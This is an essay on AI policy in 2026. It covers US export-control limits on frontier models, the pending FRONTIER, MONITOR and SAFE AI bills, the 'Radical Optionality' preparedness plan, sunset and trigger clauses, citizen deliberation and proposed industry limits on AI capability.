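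On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared it for a broad launch on 8 July. That month CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

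The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) pointed out that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and therefore excludes the strongest Chinese models. In November, the technology news site The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the details were still secret.

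A more public arrangement followed when six leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House. It gave no dates for its four commitments, and in September Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, reported doubts about how anyone would enforce it. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form safety-monitoring teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

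### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The open questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies may share their models with other governments.

Conner had set out the reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. No single step amounts to a licence, but together they let the government set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. A company can refuse a request in theory. But when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products, so the request carried a threat.

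An analysis on the law site Just Security had argued that the June order could not have created mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But a statute does authorize export controls, and courts have little to review when a company agrees to a government request. The government could therefore gain much of the effect of licensing without the hearings, published criteria and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

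Secrecy makes this a problem for democracy as well as for AI companies. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to the best model before an election and denies it to the other party's. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but without published rules, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did. The actual administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which made it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason for the June controls.

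The government's defenders can point out that it acted about two months after the Mythos announcement, and that a law drafted in 2025 might not have fitted the problem. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 19 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 after 12, whereas the EU took eight months to move a deadline. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order provides a framework for a workable system, though she criticises Trump for leaving it voluntary.

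Speed is a stronger argument in this defence than reversibility. Each restriction was easy to reverse, but the practice of asking permission has lasted, and one of the bills now in Congress would make it law. Officials could reverse the restrictions easily because they could act alone and without published criteria, which also made it just as easy to impose new ones.

Ball correctly predicted in 2024 that the government would not ignore a dangerous model. But its response showed signs of a disorderly transition. It came without notice, ten days after an official promise that seemed to rule it out, and it used an old power for a purpose its drafters had not intended.

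The Commerce Department already had experts who could test AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. If Transformer's account is correct, the department still imposed the controls without a formal test. It lacked a settled procedure for turning the testers' findings into a decision, with a named decision-maker, a standard of evidence and a right of appeal.

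An earlier law would have helped only if its powers had already taken effect. The EU had passed its AI law two years earlier, but the Commission could not order a general-purpose model off the market until August 2026, a month after Anthropic restored its models.

### Three bills and an 18-month wait

Congress began to draft a permanent system in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The pair introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By mid-September,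 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Only 17 months earlier, Congress had come close to suspending those laws for a decade.

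| Proposal | Who would test models | Conditions for release | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before every release of an advanced model | None |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with a power to block release | Maloy |

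The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". If Congress passed the act on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. The 18 months before that January include the Senate's July 2025 vote on state laws, the Mythos announcement, the export controls and the repeal of Colorado's act.

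The wait would give the regulator time to hire the evaluators and write the standards it needs. Europe had to postpone its high-risk duties because it tried to apply them before the standards existed. A government could shorten the wait by hiring some of the evaluators before the bill passes, which is one of the clearest practical arguments for building capacity early.

In the meantime, the draft would give the Commerce Secretary power to issue emergency orders halting a model almost at once. The sponsors promise strong due process and say this authority would be for "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But for a year and a half, the country would have the emergency power without most of the ordinary system around it. That would still be an improvement on June 2026 if the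 law required the government to give reasons and let companies appeal.

Supporters of these bills have tried to answer the worry about lock-in. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt" as the technology changes. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that writing perfect rules and leaving them fixed will not work. He prefers independent verifiers accountable for results.

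The James Madison Institute objects that if the government can stop the release of a model, a later administration will use that power as a political weapon. This is a good reason to limit the power but a weaker reason to leave things as they are, since the administration showed in June that it could already stop a release under other laws. Conner would let an administration restrict a model only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the restriction.

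### How far a few cases can settle the question

Early AI laws do not always lock in, since the EU amended its act and Colorado repealed one. These cases also show that a government without an AI law can respond quickly. But half a dozen measures are too few to show how often early rules fail or how often late action becomes disorderly.

The cases also influenced one another. Colorado's legislators were reconsidering their act while the EU was delaying its own, and both faced the same political pressure against regulation. The two retreats are therefore weaker evidence against early rules than two unrelated failures would be. These governments also differ in ways other than timing, which makes the effect of timing hard to isolate. In the main example of late action, the administration was already in a legal fight with the company it restricted, and a different president might have improvised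 more fairly.

None of these governments has yet faced mass unemployment caused by AI, or an election whose losers rejected the result because of AI. The cases involve disputes between officials and companies, with little sign of the unrest that people fear delay will cause.

The next model that alarms governments as Mythos did may allow a fairer comparison. The European Commission can now use powers written for general-purpose models. Unless Congress acts first, the United States will again have to rely on older laws and companies' consent.

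## What can be prepared now without fixing rules too soon?

A government can get ready for the next alarming model without deciding today what to forbid. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, set out the fullest plan for doing this. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, and they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

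1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what harm or good will follow, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so it can't wait until the technology exists.

The plan therefore takes into account both the main reason to wait, that nobody can predict AI, and the main reason to act early, that capacity is slow to build.

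### What the plan contains

Much of the plan is about information. Developers would report their safety test results and security measures to a government office, and publish a less sensitive version. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Auditors would later check whether companies' safety plans were adequate and whether companies followed them.

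Employees also need protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. Releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects people who report catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger. American railway workers already have a similar right to report hazards.

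Winter and Bullock would let agencies define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. But the fixed threshold was probably meant to assure small companies that the law would never apply to them, and they would lose that assurance if an agency could change the definition.

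The plan would also have Congress give CAISI, the government's AI testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. Agencies would hire more experts than today's rules require and keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists for emergencies. The government would write security standards for AI laboratories, since it cannot control a model that another country has already stolen. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a broad override would probably last for years with nothing to replace the state laws.

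### Is it really so cheap?

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That is believable for a few reports a year. They acknowledge that audits cost more. Any of these duties could also grow.

They call the plan radical because they would spend almost without limit on it. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would be worth the money. But that reasoning would justify nearly any programme that someone thought had a small chance of helping. Legislative time and expertise are also scarce. A Congress that passes 27 laws in a year has little room for ten AI bills, and the few experts who can test advanced models can't work everywhere at once. In the earlier invented example, with a one-in-five chance of losing the opportunity to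 reform, building capacity was better than simply waiting only if it cost less than 2.25.

Winter and Bullock also answer four objections, including the concern that officials with new powers will start to see problems that seem to call for them. They reply that most of their measures gather information and cannot be used to punish anyone, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Bullock added in July 2026 that companies might want a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded action, because the alternative would be a clumsy one.

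Another objection is that flexible agencies are less democratic than legislatures. Winter and Bullock would limit what Congress delegates, and they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take over AI development in an emergency, with even less public say. They also argue that relying on private regulators would still require a public office to license those regulators and be able to force a reckless company to obey.

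They find it hardest to answer the objection that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself, the danger that Peterson's model describes. For this reason they left wider emergency powers out of the plan. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. The export controls on Anthropic's models, two months after the essay appeared, supported their caution about emergency powers, because White House supervision is little protection when the White House itself is acting.

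The plan leaves open when a government should stop preparing and start regulating. Lawmakers can settle part of this in advance by writing into a law when it starts, when it ends and what would bring it into force.

### Laws with a start date, an end date and a check-up

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a bad rule easier to remove, because its opponents only have to block renewal rather than win a vote to repeal it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Renewal had become easier than letting them expire, because agencies had built their work around the powers and politicians did not want to be blamed for the next attack.

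Sunset clauses can also end laws that nearly everyone wants to keep. A 2015 law that protects American companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 because its extension was in a spending bill that Congress could not agree on. Sunset clauses therefore suit restrictions and emergency powers better than they suit a testing laboratory, whose staff would start looking for other jobs as the expiry date approached.

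A sunrise clause delays a law until someone can enforce it. The European Commission first proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties start a set time after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The EU chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but could pass again before the standards are finished. Opponents can use a sunrise clause to keep a law from ever starting by refusing to fund the agency that would enforce it or by dragging out the preparations.

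A default rule, which takes effect automatically when an agency misses its deadline, can remove the reward for delay. Kornbluh (2026) recommends such rules in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* and points to American law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for this waste and banned companies from burying any that still had no standard in May 1990. This gave companies that wanted to keep burying waste a reason to help the agency finish. But an agency may rush out a poor standard to avoid an intolerable default.

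Some laws require officials to review them at set intervals, but most review clauses require only a report, which ministers can ignore. Canada's 1997 pension reform created a stronger process, in which federal and provincial finance ministers must review the plan every three years. If the chief actuary finds contributions too low and the ministers can't agree on a remedy, contributions rise and pensions stop keeping up with prices. Neither workers nor pensioners want that, so ministers have a reason to agree. AI policy has no equivalent of the actuary's calculation, but a law could still specify what happens if a review ends in deadlock.

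### A trigger for job losses

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that brings a prepared measure into force. Winter and Bullock favour rules of this kind, which they call if-then commitments. These commitments let a legislature debate its response before anyone knows exactly who will need it.

The United States already uses one for income support. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has offered up to 13 more weeks of unemployment payments in states where unemployment is high and rising. In the basic version, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must average at least 5% over 13 weeks. It must also be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, unemployment stayed high for so long that states began to fail the second test. Congress let them compare with three years earlier instead, but by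 late 2012 nearly every state had lost the programme, although national unemployment was still about 8%.

AI could cause the same problem. Suppose 76% of young adults have jobs, and AI cuts the share to 73% and keeps it there. A trigger that compares each year with the average of the previous two would show a gap of 3 points at first. Two years later it would show no gap, and the support would stop even though employment had not recovered.

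A trigger for AI job losses might read like this:

> If the seasonally adjusted share of people aged 20 to 34 who are in work, averaged over six months, falls at least 2 percentage points below its 2024–26 average, the national statistics office shall announce this within 15 days. Anyone of that age who is looking for work may then claim income support, even if they have never worked. The support ends when the share has stayed within 1 point of the 2024–26 average for six months, or after two years unless the legislature renews it.

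Every part of this clause involves a choice that somebody could reasonably make differently.

The choice of statistic matters most. The number of people claiming unemployment benefits is available weekly but excludes graduates who have never had a job. The official unemployment rate includes those graduates but excludes people who have given up looking. The share of people in work reflects both groups, though it also falls when more young people choose to study. The age limit is another compromise, because it directs help to the people a hiring slowdown hits first but gives nothing to a 40-year-old freelance translator.

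The clause doesn't mention AI because no statistics office can reliably say which jobs AI removed. An ordinary recession would therefore also trigger it. That is acceptable for income support, since people without work need money whatever the cause, but the same trigger would be a poor basis for restricting AI itself.

A lower threshold brings help sooner but causes more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the US government should automatically send people money when the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That signal had an excellent record in past recessions. It went off again in the summer of 2024, partly because more people were looking for work, but no recession began that year. In the draft above, 2 points means roughly 1.3 million Americans. A legislature could add an earlier stage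 at 1 point that would only require ministers to publish a plan and check that the payment system worked.

Whoever certifies the figure will come under pressure, since billions of dollars may depend on it. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. Publishing the formula and the data would let outsiders repeat the calculation, and a court could then order a reluctant government to pay. The law also needs a rule for missing data. A government shutdown stopped the bureau from surveying households in October 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month.

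The support stops at 1 point rather than 2 so that small changes in the figure don't keep switching it on and off. If AI permanently reduced the number of jobs, the share would never recover, and the two-year limit would force a vote. The trigger can only give people time to debate a permanent scheme and who should pay for it. It also needs money and a working payment system already in place, as India's job guarantee had before each failed monsoon.

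### Plans and rehearsals

A continuity plan sets out how an institution will keep working when something it depends on fails. Estonia keeps copies of essential state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the government can keep working after an attack at home. A plan for AI might cover a benefits office that suddenly loses the model its software runs on. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable for 19 days in June 2026. An office that had relied on it to sort claims would have needed another model it had already tested, or enough trained people to do the work by hand.

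Rehearsals are a cheap way to find gaps in such plans. An election authority could spend a day practising its response to a convincing fake video of a candidate, released the night before the vote, and learn that nobody knew who was allowed to issue a correction. The usual failure is not acting on what a rehearsal reveals. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for one. They had not finished carrying out most of its 22 recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. Giving each recommendation an owner, a deadline and a budget would help, though ministers will still be tempted to spend the money on something more visible to voters.

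Plans also can't settle questions of power that politicians have avoided, such as how to replace members of the US House of Representatives quickly after a mass killing.

### Standing bodies for public deliberation

A permanent forum would let citizens discuss a problem before it becomes an emergency. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) argues for rapid investment in representative deliberation, so that the ability to make democratic decisions grows with the power of AI.

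California has gone furthest among American states. Its Engaged California programme began after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. More than 900 people affected by the fires used the online platform, according to the Miami Herald's *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, and the process produced 19 recommendations. California then used the platform to ask state employees how to improve services. In May 2026 the state opened a discussion of AI to all Californians.

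The results came out in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. A legislator could agree with all three and still not know which trade-offs Californians would accept for them, such as higher electricity bills or slower medical research.

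democracy.community's *The Democracy Column* pointed out early on that the programme would not have existed without Governor Gavin Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027. A law described in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) gives it a permanent basis from 1 January. Outside organisations may help fund the programme, but they may not choose its topics or take part in the discussions. Each year the office must report whether the state carried out earlier recommendations and whether doing so solved the problem.

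The law has a kind of sunrise clause, under which the duty to hold deliberations applies only when the legislature funds them. A future legislature could therefore keep the law but never fund the programme. Other agencies must help with topics they know about. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, warned that this could cost them more than $150,000 a year in total, and the bill gave them no money for it. This is a small example of Huntington's worry about inviting participation without the staff to deal with it.

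Engaged California also lets people opt in, so those with strong views or free time may dominate. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has instead drawn citizens by lot. A standing council of 24 of them chooses the topics, and the regional parliament must explain why if it rejects a recommendation. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, so it is unclear how well the model would work for California's 39 million.

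In *Work in Progress* (2026), a paper for the British think tank Demos, Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer treat bodies like these as one part of a larger effort to repair democratic institutions. They argue that many democratic practices date from the nineteenth century, and they draw on more than 50 experiments from over 25 countries. They want governments to strengthen elections, scrutiny, public services and participation together, and to invest in "cognitive infrastructure", meaning tools that help a society pool what it knows. Continually testing and renewing institutions would avoid relying entirely on one large reform. But a collection of promising experiments tends to leave out those that closed without much notice.

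### A busier government, or a better one?

All of this assumes that a government with more capacity will make better decisions. The economist James Broughel (2026) disagrees in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, arguing that officials respond to incentives and that better tools don't change those incentives. An agency with AI could write longer and more convincing justifications for decisions it had already made for other reasons.

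His main example is public comment on draft regulations. Almost all of the 52 US government offices in one official survey said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. Writing a good comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer, so a detailed one suggested that the sender knew something and had something at stake. AI removes that signal, because anyone can now produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing.

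Suppose 100 informed people and 50 others comment on a rule, and an official has time to check 20 comments properly. About 13 of those will come from informed people. If AI raises the number of other comments to 950, only about two will. The official may reasonably stop considering comments, and then the informed people have no reason to write. Broughel compares this with the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough to make selling one worthwhile.

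Broughel was responding to Nick Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University and had argued that AI could make bureaucracy easier to understand. In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could also supply some of the pressure, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly, which few of them now have time to do.

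Caputo's reply works best where outsiders can see the evidence and act on what they find. The Trump administration's testing framework is secret, so AI couldn't help citizens check how officials apply it. Broughel's argument applies strongly to offices that mainly produce reports, but less to a laboratory that tests models, because the laboratory's results can turn out to be right or wrong.

Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, wants to change the incentives by law. Congress would give an expert agency specific duties, firm deadlines and its own funding. Companies would have to prove that a model met safety standards, independent testers would check, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules. She trusts agencies with the details less than Winter and Bullock do, partly because the Supreme Court has allowed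 the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

A flexible definition lets an agency keep up with the technology, but a dishonest agency could use it to exempt its friends. Specific duties are harder to evade, but Congress would have to choose them now and accept the risks of acting early. Kornbluh also cites with approval Senator Mark Kelly's plan to give agencies six months to publish safety standards, though Europe's standards bodies failed to finish theirs in nearly two years. It might work better to fix the duties to test, publish and respond by a certain date, and keep the technical thresholds flexible.

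### Slowing AI instead

Governments would also have more time to prepare if AI advanced more slowly. In the earlier example of a four-year reform, starting in two years left an expected gap of 1.5 years. If every possible date for the disruption were two years later, the expected gap would shrink to half a year, the same as if the government had started at once with the original dates. But if the government responded by waiting another two years to start, the gap would return to 1.5 years.

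Support for slowing AI development grew in 2026, even among the companies building it. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for setting the pace of AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which explains that this ability does not yet exist because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

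Two laboratories deciding whether to slow down can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each values the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. An agreement can change this only if each laboratory can check that the other is keeping it.

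On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The idea resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that companies would set the limits for themselves.

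A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words (or parts of words) that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

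A model that gave four successive words the probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼ would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is simple, and in past models better prediction has usually gone with greater ability.

A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity could become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. Thresholds based on training compute have the same weakness. Tests for particular dangerous abilities would be harder to get round, though testers would have to keep replacing those that developers had learned to pass.

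Even a good limit would help with only some kinds of disruption. It could delay systems that no one knows how to control, giving governments more time to build testing laboratories and negotiate treaties. It would help courts and job-seekers much less, because the models that write legal claims and do entry-level office work are already in public use. Slowing AI would also postpone its benefits, including new medicines, and a country that kept to the limit might fall behind one that didn't.

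### Sorting the measures

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume a competent government in a rich democracy.

| Measure | Public and private cost | How easy to reverse | Lead time | Worthwhile if AI progress stalls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset, sunrise and review clauses | Very low | Easy to amend with the law | None beyond the law itself | Yes |
| Continuity plans and rehearsals | Low | Easy | Weeks to months | Yes |
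| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | Low, if the duties stay narrow | Moderate | Months to two years | Partly |
| Standing public deliberation | Low to moderate | Easy, perhaps too easy | One to two years | Yes, if officials act on the results |
| Testing staff and a reserve corps | Moderate | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | One to several years | Partly |
| Income support with a trigger | Low until it starts, then high | Moderate, but hard while people depend on it | One to several years | Yes |
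| Agreed capability limits | Possibly very high | Easy to abandon, hard to restore | Unknown | Mostly no |

Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would mostly be redundant if AI stopped improving well short of transformative systems. They concede too much about some of these measures, because criminals would go on using today's models and somebody would still need to test those models and report what went wrong. But fewer testers would be enough, and a reserve corps would have little to do.

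Measures that also address older problems would waste the least if AI disruption doesn't arrive as expected. Recessions, power cuts and disputed elections will happen with or without AI, and a benefits system that can pay first-time job-seekers would be useful in any recession. Such a system is also among the slowest of these measures to build. American states with old computers found in 2020 that passing an emergency law could not give them one in time.
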